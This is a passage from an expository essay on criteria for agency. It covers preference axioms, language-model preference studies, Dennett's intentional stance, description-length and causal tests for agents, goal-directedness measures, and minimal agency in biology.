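A dealer might try to exploit the gap. Suppose she owns the egg and a dollar:

1. The dealer offers her the album in exchange for both. She has no preference either way, so she may accept.
2. He then offers her the egg, without the dollar, in exchange for the album. Again she has no preference, so she may accept.

If she makes both trades, she ends up with the egg alone when she could have kept the egg and the dollar. However, her preferences don't force her to make both trades. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option that is worse, by her own preferences, than one she has already turned down. When she took the album, she turned down the egg with the dollar. The egg alone is worse than that, so she keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album.

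Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the rule did require this of an agent who has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because it is worse than X, so she must take Z, even though she likes Z less than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Everything she could get by turning down X was therefore worse than X, and she would have foreseen this and kept X.

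A simpler rule would be to trade only for things she strictly prefers. That protects her from this dealer but can make her miss a bargain. Suppose she has only the egg, and a more generous dealer will swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Under the simpler rule, she refuses the first trade and never gets the dollar.

Thornley's rule has the odd consequence that a person's choices depend on their past. Someone who inherited the album could trade it for the egg, but someone who gave up the egg and a dollar to get the album could not. An observer who saw only the latest offer might wrongly conclude that the two had different preferences. This makes preferences harder to infer from choices, but it doesn't make either person less capable. Satisfying all four axioms therefore seems too strict a test for agency, since many people have preferential gaps and people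 are clear examples of agents.

### Whether the utility function is inside the chooser

A utility function that represents someone's choices need not exist in her head. In the holiday example, the traveller only chose between holidays, and the friend calculated the 0.7. This also makes "maximize expected utility" strange advice, because someone who satisfies the axioms already does so, and someone who violates them has no such function to maximize.

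The giant lookup table is the clearest example of a system that can satisfy the axioms without storing utilities. It does so if its entries are the choices of a perfectly consistent person. But storing utilities for 500 options takes far less room than storing answers for all 124,750 pairs, so consistency across many options is some evidence that a system stores utilities. Researchers have tried to turn this kind of evidence into proof with several theorems about whether competence alone requires such internal structure.

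A rock satisfies the axioms if it is described as indifferent among all lotteries. Such indifference is complete, transitive and consistent with the other two axioms, and no dealer can extract money from the rock. But a rock has no options to choose between, so the criterion must also require that the thing could have acted differently and that its actions depend on what it has observed.

A thermostat meets that condition in a small way, since it has two actions and picks one according to the temperature. It could be said to prefer a room at its setting to a colder one. However, it cannot respond to gambles, so nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it would accept a 10% chance of a freezing room to avoid the certainty of a slightly chilly one. An observer who assigns it a utility function that ranks these options is inventing the ranking. The thermostat therefore has at most a crude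 ranking of temperatures, and it fails the part of the criterion about uncertainty.

Markets are harder to classify. Suppose a dollar buys 0.90 euros, a euro buys 160 yen, and 142 yen buy a dollar. A trader can turn $100 into 90 euros, then 14,400 yen, then about $101.41. She is running a money pump on the market, and as others join in, their trades move the exchange rates until they are consistent. This happens although the market has no central record of what anything is worth.

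Consistent prices still don't give the market preferences of its own. Suppose two co-owners of the egg will trade it only if both agree, and one prefers the egg while the other prefers the album. They will keep whichever item they have, and adding a dollar to either item may not change this. Each has complete preferences, but together they behave as if they had a preferential gap. A market that makes only trades both sides agree to can have the same gaps, so it is an agent only on a loose version of this criterion.

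### Testing the preferences of language models

A language model can answer questions about gambles, so researchers can test it much as the friend tested the traveller. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid hitting the Earth. Each model saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and combined the answers from both orders of the options.

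Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome a range of utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². They then looked for the values that best fitted the model's choices, using this formula for how often it should pick x over y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the difference between the means, relative to the spread, into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

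In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. Larger models' choices also fitted a utility function better. The researchers then tested gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and found that in more capable models the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

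Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They inferred this ratio, rather than asking the model for it, by fitting a curve for each country to the model's utilities for saving different numbers of people, then finding the numbers at which the curves gave equal utility. They also trained simple probes to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. This is evidence that the models contain the information, but it doesn't prove that they use it to choose.

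The most common criticism concerned the order of the options. On close questions, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whatever the options were. Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Treating such answers as a 50–50 split made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices, which supports their reading. However, a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Distinguishing them requires improving one option slightly and checking whether the model then prefers it.

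Another critic objected to the wording, which presents the options as "observations about the state of the world." A model might take this as a question about which news it would rather hear. It could then choose an unexpected gift of $30 over a child being saved, because doctors save children every day and one more rescue is hardly news. The researchers found similar utilities in GPT-4o and its smaller version when they changed the language, the phrasing or the option labels, but these checks can't rule out a misreading common to all versions of the question.

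In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a more demanding test by making outcomes better or worse in steps. They built 100 "ladders", each with one of the original outcomes in the middle, three weaker versions below it and three stronger ones above. They compared every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A consistent chooser should never become less likely to pick an outcome as it improves. The table gives the share of comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models met this condition across all seven steps.

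| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. But the test is strict, because a model fails a comparison if it picks an outcome 50% of the time at one step and 45% at the next, even if its choices rise everywhere else. The scores are also far above chance, since seven different values in random order would be fully ascending only about once in 5,040 tries. The models seem to have measurable preferences, but ones too uneven for a single utility function to describe exactly.

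Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, also found large inconsistencies when they asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. The models had to estimate someone else's preferences, for example how much a person would pay for an item. The inconsistencies are therefore a reason for caution about using models as advisers, but weaker evidence about any preferences the models themselves may have.

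The criterion requires an agent to act on its preferences as well as choose consistently. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven models. They first repeated the forced choices, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

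The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When told to try their hardest, the models produced the winning version 76.8% of the time, so they were capable of better work. They also did worse work when winning would fund something plainly harmful, and that work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no outcome attached.

One reader of *Do LLMs have desires*, a shorter account of the study, suggested that the models were already writing as well as they could. This is unlikely, because they wrote better when told to try harder. Another reader suspected that the models knew the sponsor was fictional. The reply was that harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did have an effect, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion. A third reader cited research in which models' reports of their motivation matched their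 choices. That research concerned how much a model liked different tasks, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the reward.

Effort is also only one way to act on a preference. A model might consistently choose one outcome over another and still write every essay equally well. The study had no human participants, so it is unclear whether a sponsor's promise would improve a human writer's essay either.

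## Agency as the best explanation of behaviour

People predict one another from beliefs and desires without measuring anyone's utilities. Suppose a woman says on the telephone, "Bringing the boss to dinner? Pick up a bottle of wine." Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires. He compares three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances.

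- The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what a thing is made of. A cook takes it when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
- The design stance assumes that a thing will work as its design intends. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This stops working if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, and then only physics will help.
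- The intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

Dennett's rule is to assume that a thing believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For people, the desires to ascribe start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. One first assumes perfect rationality, then lowers the estimate as needed. The predictions are rarely exact. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and someone using the intentional stance can narrow the prediction to those few even when they can't tell which will be played.

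Dennett writes about "true believers" rather than agents. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies his view to agency. On this account, an agent is anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and how it works inside is secondary.

An obvious objection is that this makes everything an agent. Dennett says that the stance works a little on clams, on apple trees that "conclude" too early that spring has come, and even on lightning, which "wants" to reach the ground. He also considers a lectern. If it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit, so the stance adds no predictive power there. But with people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often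 the only practical way to predict what they will do.

### Whether agency is a matter of taste

Whether it is practical to attribute beliefs to something depends on who is predicting its behaviour. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Stich quotes a passage in which Dennett wrote that the question could be "settled pragmatically", without asking whether the object really has beliefs. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to attribute beliefs to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they understand human beings as completely as the engineer understands the thermostat. People would then seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with human limitations.

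Dennett replies that anyone is free to take the stance or not, but how well it works is "perfectly objective". Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares and can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett accepts that when someone is confused or self-deceived, two sets of beliefs may fit equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. He thinks this, too, is an objective fact about the person.

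This is a good answer to the charge that agency is a matter of taste, but it doesn't settle how much predictive success is enough to call something an agent. Writers also disagree about what such success proves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, this is good evidence that the system really is an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a thing's real nature. Dennett is closer to the first view, since he thinks having a belief consists only in being predictable in the right way.

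Being able to describe a system as pursuing a goal proves very little. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show that any system with inputs and outputs acts optimally for at least one combination of a goal and a belief about which environment it is in that we could ascribe to it. This combination may be trivial. For example, if the goal is certain to be met whatever happens, all behaviour is optimal. A useful test therefore has to compare the goal-based description with an alternative.

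### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule that gives an output for each input, or as an agent, which has a goal and chooses actions that serve it. They leave out the design stance.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, which plays Go well even without any search, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers needed to describe it as a device. The giant lookup table would count as an agent for the same reason.

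To compare the descriptions, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. If the two kinds of description are equally likely at the start, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each kind covers many possible descriptions, so its probability is a weighted average over all of them. In the idealized version of the method, each additional bit of length halves a description's weight.

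Suppose only one description of each kind fits, and both predict the behaviour perfectly. The device description takes 40 bits and the agent description takes 32. The odds in favour of the agent are then:

2⁻³² / 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁸ = 256 to 1

This is a probability of about 99.6%, which a poor fit would reduce. For example, if the agent description gave the observed behaviour a probability of only 1/16, it would lose four of its eight bits, and the odds would fall to 16 to 1.

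Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, with a triangle that moves one square at a time. The device descriptions were rules that choose the triangle's next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. The table shows how many bits each kind of description needed to account for five of the paths, and the description that needed fewer bits is the better explanation. The figures are converted from the natural-logarithm units of the original results.

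| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Going in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heading for one balloon, then changing to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The direct path gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout path gives even higher odds, because the balloon was so hard to reach that getting there was unlikely without that goal. The change of balloons favours an agent only if the agent descriptions allow goals to change. Otherwise they need 132.9 bits, and the device description is better. The device description was also much better for a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall, even though the triangle might seem to want to avoid walls.

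These results probably match what most people would say about the paths. However, the experimenters were free to choose the triangle's paths, and they didn't compare the results with human judgements. A triangle that went purposefully to an empty corner might have looked like a device, because the list had only four goals.

A more general difficulty is that a device description can be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. The agent description can therefore be shorter by at most about the length of the planner, however complicated the behaviour is. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalizing devices for computing time. But agents' planning would then carry no penalty, and nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the number of bits counted for a goal. The result depends partly on the observer's scoring rules, although observers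 who use the same rules will get the same answer.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that very small systems leave little to compress. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and can go either way. It could follow only four rules, so specifying one takes two bits. Even an agent description of zero length would save only those two bits, so the odds in favour of agency could never exceed 4 to 1, however much the mouse wanted the cheese. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the mouse either wants the cheese or doesn't. It matters less to someone who agrees with Dennett, because a goal explains little when the rule is already so short.

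Kenton and colleagues also object that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that blocks a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but only because it happens to be the right size. A defender of the method can reply that "it stays where it is" is an even shorter description of the rock than one that gives it a goal, as it was for the lectern. Kenton and colleagues prefer a causal definition, in which agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects.

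### Measuring goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that something is an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues instead measure how strongly its behaviour indicates a particular goal. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better the behaviour can be predicted by assuming the goal than by guessing at random.

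In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1, and missing it has a utility of −1. If the researchers assumed that the mouse always makes the best choice, a single mistake would refute the goal. They therefore consider every level of success and, for each one, take the most random behaviour that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and maximizing it avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single choice, this gives:

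P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The value of β that best predicts this is ln 2, because the two actions then have weights of 2 and 1/2, and 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to what the mouse does, minus the same figure for a random guess:

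0.8 ln(0.8) + 0.2 ln(0.2) − ln(0.5) = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that finds it 60% of the time scores only 0.02. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the opposite goal predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score.

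Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged. A system that can't affect whether a goal is met scores zero for that goal. The maximum score rises with the number of choices, so a system making ten independent choices like the mouse's could score up to 6.9.

If the goal is unknown, one can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues measured both the score for the official goal and the score for the best-fitting goal in a simulated world of 40 squares, where a system had to reach a goal while wind pushed it towards a cliff. Both scores fell when they made the system act at random more often. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the official goal fell, because doing well was now weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because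 the system always went to the nearest goal squares, as if it were pursuing those in particular.

The search raises the problem of Shah's twitching robot, which maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring systems only on goals that concern something other than their own actions. Without that restriction, any system that never acts at random would get the maximum score. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. Researchers must still choose which outcomes to examine, and a system may pursue something that nobody thought to measure. The score also depends on the situations a system meets, so two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations.

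Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and a maze with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These cases are weak objections to such a measure. If every action has the same result, the score is zero for all behaviour, which is sensible if a score of zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence about the goal.

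Their point about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, some protein or just an end to its hunger. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same movements. Researchers could tell some of them apart by offering other foods, but there would always be more detailed goals that these tests couldn't separate. The score can still show that "it wants the cheese" predicts the mouse's movements far better than chance, but not that this is the only correct description of what the mouse wants.

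### Agency relative to a frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that even the conditions for agency depend on the observer's choices. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They claim that each condition holds only relative to a prior choice, and that a frame of reference includes all four choices.

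1. The boundary. A person using a stick to feel the way could end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
2. The variables that describe causes. Whether a system starts its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes. People say that a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, but one could also describe falling as something the wall does.
3. A principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A rock rolling downhill can be said to want to reach the bottom, or to want to convince everyone that it is a rock.
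4. The changes that count as adaptation. A system that follows a fixed rule changes its output when its input changes, but the rule itself never changes.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary because the system itself doesn't fix them, and they think each has reasonable alternatives that lead to different answers. They suggest that Dennett's test of usefulness could serve as a rule for choosing between frames, but say it is unclear which such rules are defensible. They also say they have no formal proof.

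Their examples show that an observer has to make some choices before asking whether a thing is an agent, but not that all the choices are equally good. Someone could draw a boundary around half a thermostat and a piece of the wall behind it, but this wouldn't help them predict anything useful. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but physics has a formula for converting one observer's measurement into another's. Abel and colleagues offer no equivalent for agency, so when two people disagree about whether something is an agent, it can be hard to tell whether they are using different frames or one of them is wrong.

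### The thermostat and natural selection

Abel and colleagues discuss the thermostat but not natural selection. Their four choices apply to both.

| Choice | Thermostat | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The box on the wall, or the box with its heater | A population's genes, or the population with its predators and climate |
| Source of action | The thermostat turns on the heating, or the cold does | Selection removes slow rabbits, or foxes do |
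| Goal | A room at 20 °C, or no goal beyond following its wiring | More copies of successful genes, or no goal beyond births and deaths |
| Adaptation | The heating responds to the temperature, or the rule stays the same | Genes change with the environment, or the process stays the same |

Taking the first option in each row makes both of them agents, and taking the second rules both out.

The other tests give more definite answers about the thermostat, but the answers differ. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally long. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the thermostat's goal-directedness is 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse's, if the room is too cold as often as it is too warm and the thermostat always switches the heating correctly.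 The results differ because MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random guessing, while Orseau and colleagues compare it with the best simple rule. The simple rule is the fairer comparison for deciding whether to call something an agent, since few people think thermostats act at random.

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat has about half a dozen beliefs, but they are hardly about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If someone gave it eyes that recognize shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, each addition would make it harder to use for anything except heating rooms. Dennett thinks that at some point it would have beliefs about heat.

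Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a related result. An observer first decides which states count as good. For a thermostat, these might be room temperatures between 19 °C and 25 °C. If the thermostat can keep the room in that range, the observer can always interpret its internal states as consistently updated beliefs about its surroundings, though these beliefs may be trivial. The observer chooses what counts as good, but the thermostat's behaviour determines whether this interpretation is possible.

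The intentional stance helps with some questions about natural selection and misleads on others. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar organ can ask what it does for survival and reproduction, which is much easier than reconstructing millions of years of births and deaths. But someone who treated selection as a rational agent would expect it to plan, and would wrongly predict that the human eye has no blind spot. The rule that genes become more common when their carriers leave more offspring avoids this mistake, and is about as short as a statement of selection's supposed goal.

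A numerical example gives the same result. Suppose half of a population carries a gene with the 3% advantage used earlier, and treat each of the next 100,000 births as a choice between this gene and its rival. The better gene has a 1.03/2.03, or 50.7%, chance of getting each birth, which gives a goal-directedness of about 0.0001. The total for all the births is about 11, out of a possible 69,000. That is strong evidence against pure chance, but the births can be predicted just as well from the 3% advantage alone, without referring to a goal.

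## Agency as causal adaptation and as self-maintenance

Kenton and colleagues define agents causally, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose different prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, since it would stay as it is if the pipe got wider. To test for agency in this sense, an observer has to change the world and see whether the system responds. A tradition in biology instead bases agency on whether a system keeps itself in existence and has goals of its own.

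### Finding an agent by experiment

In Kenton and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise.

Ordinary variables describe what happens on a single run. Here they are the mouse's choice, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how often the mouse slips, the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule.

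A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

chance of cheese = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Going left gives only a 0.3 chance of getting the cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right. But a clockwork mouse that always goes right would do just as well. To tell them apart, an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead and lets both mice run many times. Going right now succeeds on only 30% of runs. The clockwork mouse keeps going right, but if the real mouse learns to go left, its decision rule depends on the mechanism that determines where the cheese is.

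This works only if the mouse can learn about the change. Moving the cheese on one run, after the mouse has settled on a rule, changes an ordinary variable but not the mechanism. The real mouse would go right and miss the cheese, just like the clockwork one.

The real mouse would also adapt to a change in the ice. If it slipped three quarters of the time, its best plan would be to choose left, since it would usually slide right. To check whether the mouse cares which square it stands on or only about getting cheese, the experimenter can hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

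The last check is to make the mouse's choice have no effect, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. A mouse that adapts for the sake of the results then has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves, so if the rule still changes, something else is causing the change.

### The algorithm and its assumptions

Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into a procedure for finding agents in any system where an experimenter can change the variables:

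1. Hold all the variables fixed except two. Vary one of them, and draw an arrow to the other if it changes. Do this for every pair, including the mechanism variables.
2. Take each arrow that runs from the mechanism behind one variable, W, to the mechanism behind another, V. Check that V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else, and that it stops responding when V no longer affects anything.
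3. If the arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a goal.
4. Treat all the decisions and goals that such arrows connect as belonging to one agent.

For the mouse, the procedure labels the choice a decision and getting the cheese a goal. The mouse's position gets neither label. The procedure gives the right answer if five assumptions hold:

- Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one decision and one goal.
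- Every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation.
- An agent that finds several rules equally good always picks the same one.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes, and the agents can learn about the change.

The assumption about separate groups fails when agents cooperate. If a robot helps a person and both have exactly the same goal, the procedure identifies them as a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose actions affect its goal only through how someone else responds to its policy. The assumption that agents choose optimally can fail too, since real mice don't always make the best choice. With weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions that respond to their effects, but it may also identify decisions that don't exist.

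The assumption that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects is close to the procedure's definition of an agent. The proof therefore shows that an experimenter could find agents of this kind, but not that this definition is the right one.

The procedure can correct mistakes about what a system is trying to influence. Some researchers worried that a system recommending articles would push readers towards extreme views, because extreme readers' clicks are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the reader's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers built this model from records of how earlier readers clicked after seeing recommendations, its predictions already include the recommendations' influence. If people responded differently to what they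 read, the model would change, and so would the system's policy. By the causal test, the system would be influencing readers' opinions in a goal-directed way.

### Counting the process that built the system

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat set to 20 °C will still switch the heater on at 18 °C and leave it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have made a thermostat that switches the heater on when the room is too warm. The system made up of the thermostat and its design process does adapt, so it counts as an agent.

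The same applies to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network to earn more reward. After training, the network's policy is frozen, so if its "left" button starts to move it right, it will generally keep pressing the same buttons. But if engineers retrain it in the changed world, the new network will press different ones. The training process is therefore an agent, but the finished network generally isn't.

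Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, examines how an agent can emerge from a training process when no single step of it is an agent. For example, a program might repeatedly choose between two slot machines, one paying out 30% of the time and the other 60%. Each step adjusts the policy slightly, using the last choice and reward. Once learning has settled, the program nearly always plays the better machine, and it would have settled on the other one if the payouts had been swapped. One can then leave out the individual steps and describe the policy as depending directly on the payouts, as an agent's would. Ånestrand compares this to moving from Dennett's physical stance to his intentional stance.

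Including the builder has some odd results. A bottle cap and its designer together pass the test, because the designer would adapt the cap to a new bottle. The digger wasp will go on inspecting her burrow even if this no longer helps wasps to leave offspring, but natural selection would eventually favour wasps that didn't inspect. So selection and the wasps would together count as an agent, even though selection plans nothing. Kenton and colleagues accept the general point that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, and consider it an insight. Critics could reply that in the thermostat's case, the test has only detected the designers.

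The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory makes it, and the reading is either correct or not. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it omits the reading, the goal becomes producing a certain kind of thermometer. These descriptions are compatible, but they support Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a frame of reference.

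What counts as a change of policy can also be unclear. A person who hears that the heater now cools will use the switch differently. A finished network might do the same if it can remember its recent actions and notice that they had the wrong effect. One observer could say that the network has changed its policy, and another that it is following the same policy with new information. The giant lookup table is the extreme case, because its entries never change but include what the person would do after weeks with a rewired heater. If "policy" means how a system behaves once it has had time to learn, the table adapts as well as the person does. The causal definition therefore covers behaviour in a wider range of situations, but it doesn't require any particular inner structure.

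### Minimal agency in biology

Biologists and philosophers of biology have tried to find the simplest thing that is an agent in its own right. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde begin with a description they hope is uncontroversial: an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They derive three conditions from this description.

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do so.
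- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo what its surroundings do to it.
- Normativity: the system regulates its activity by norms, so that it can succeed or fail.

A table, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A clock's parts hold together physically, but which of them belong to the clock depends on people's interest in telling the time. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who says that artefacts get their identity from people, whereas living things have an identity of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on forever. This is a good reason to think that some agents draw their own boundaries, but it doesn't show that all agents must, because the chain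 could stop at a person who draws the boundary of a robot.

It is harder to say what makes something the source of its own activity. One proposed criterion is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. This distinguishes a cell that pumps ions out through its membrane from one that bursts because water has flooded in, but it doesn't fit a gliding bird, which gets most of its energy from the wind and still steers towards a target with small wing movements. Another criterion is that changes inside the system regularly come before changes outside it. Barandiaran and colleagues find this inadequate too, partly because the statistical methods rely on assumptions that may not suit such complicated systems. They instead define an agent as a system that regulates its exchanges with its environment and, by doing so, helps to sustain itself.

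They also ask whether the tremors of Parkinson's disease count as agency. It seems right to say that the tremors don't, because although the movement comes from the patient's own body, a local fault causes it and it serves no purpose of hers.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. It makes its own molecular machinery and the membrane that separates it from the surrounding water. It uses its own energy to swim, and turns less often when the sugar concentration is rising, so it tends to move towards food. The norm comes from the bacterium's need to stay alive. Swimming towards a chemical that resembles food but doesn't nourish it is therefore a mistake, even if nobody observes it.

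A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't meet the conditions for agency, although it moves around by itself and returns to its charger when its battery runs low. A factory made its parts, an engineer decided where the robot ends and the charger begins, and its owner decides what counts as a clean floor. The robot can't replace a worn brush, and cleaning doesn't help keep it in existence. Most machines fail the conditions for the same reasons. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that being alive is not one of the conditions. She argues that this approach lets us recognize agency in groups, and in people combined with machines, where theories based on intentions do not.

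In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran tries to show why agents need a special kind of explanation. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule, but it may be enough to start millions of people moving to another country. Pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. This difference in energy doesn't prove much by itself, since a spark can also set off an explosion. A better reason is that the people move to get something, such as warmer weather, while gunpowder explodes whatever the result.

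### A mathematical definition of an individual

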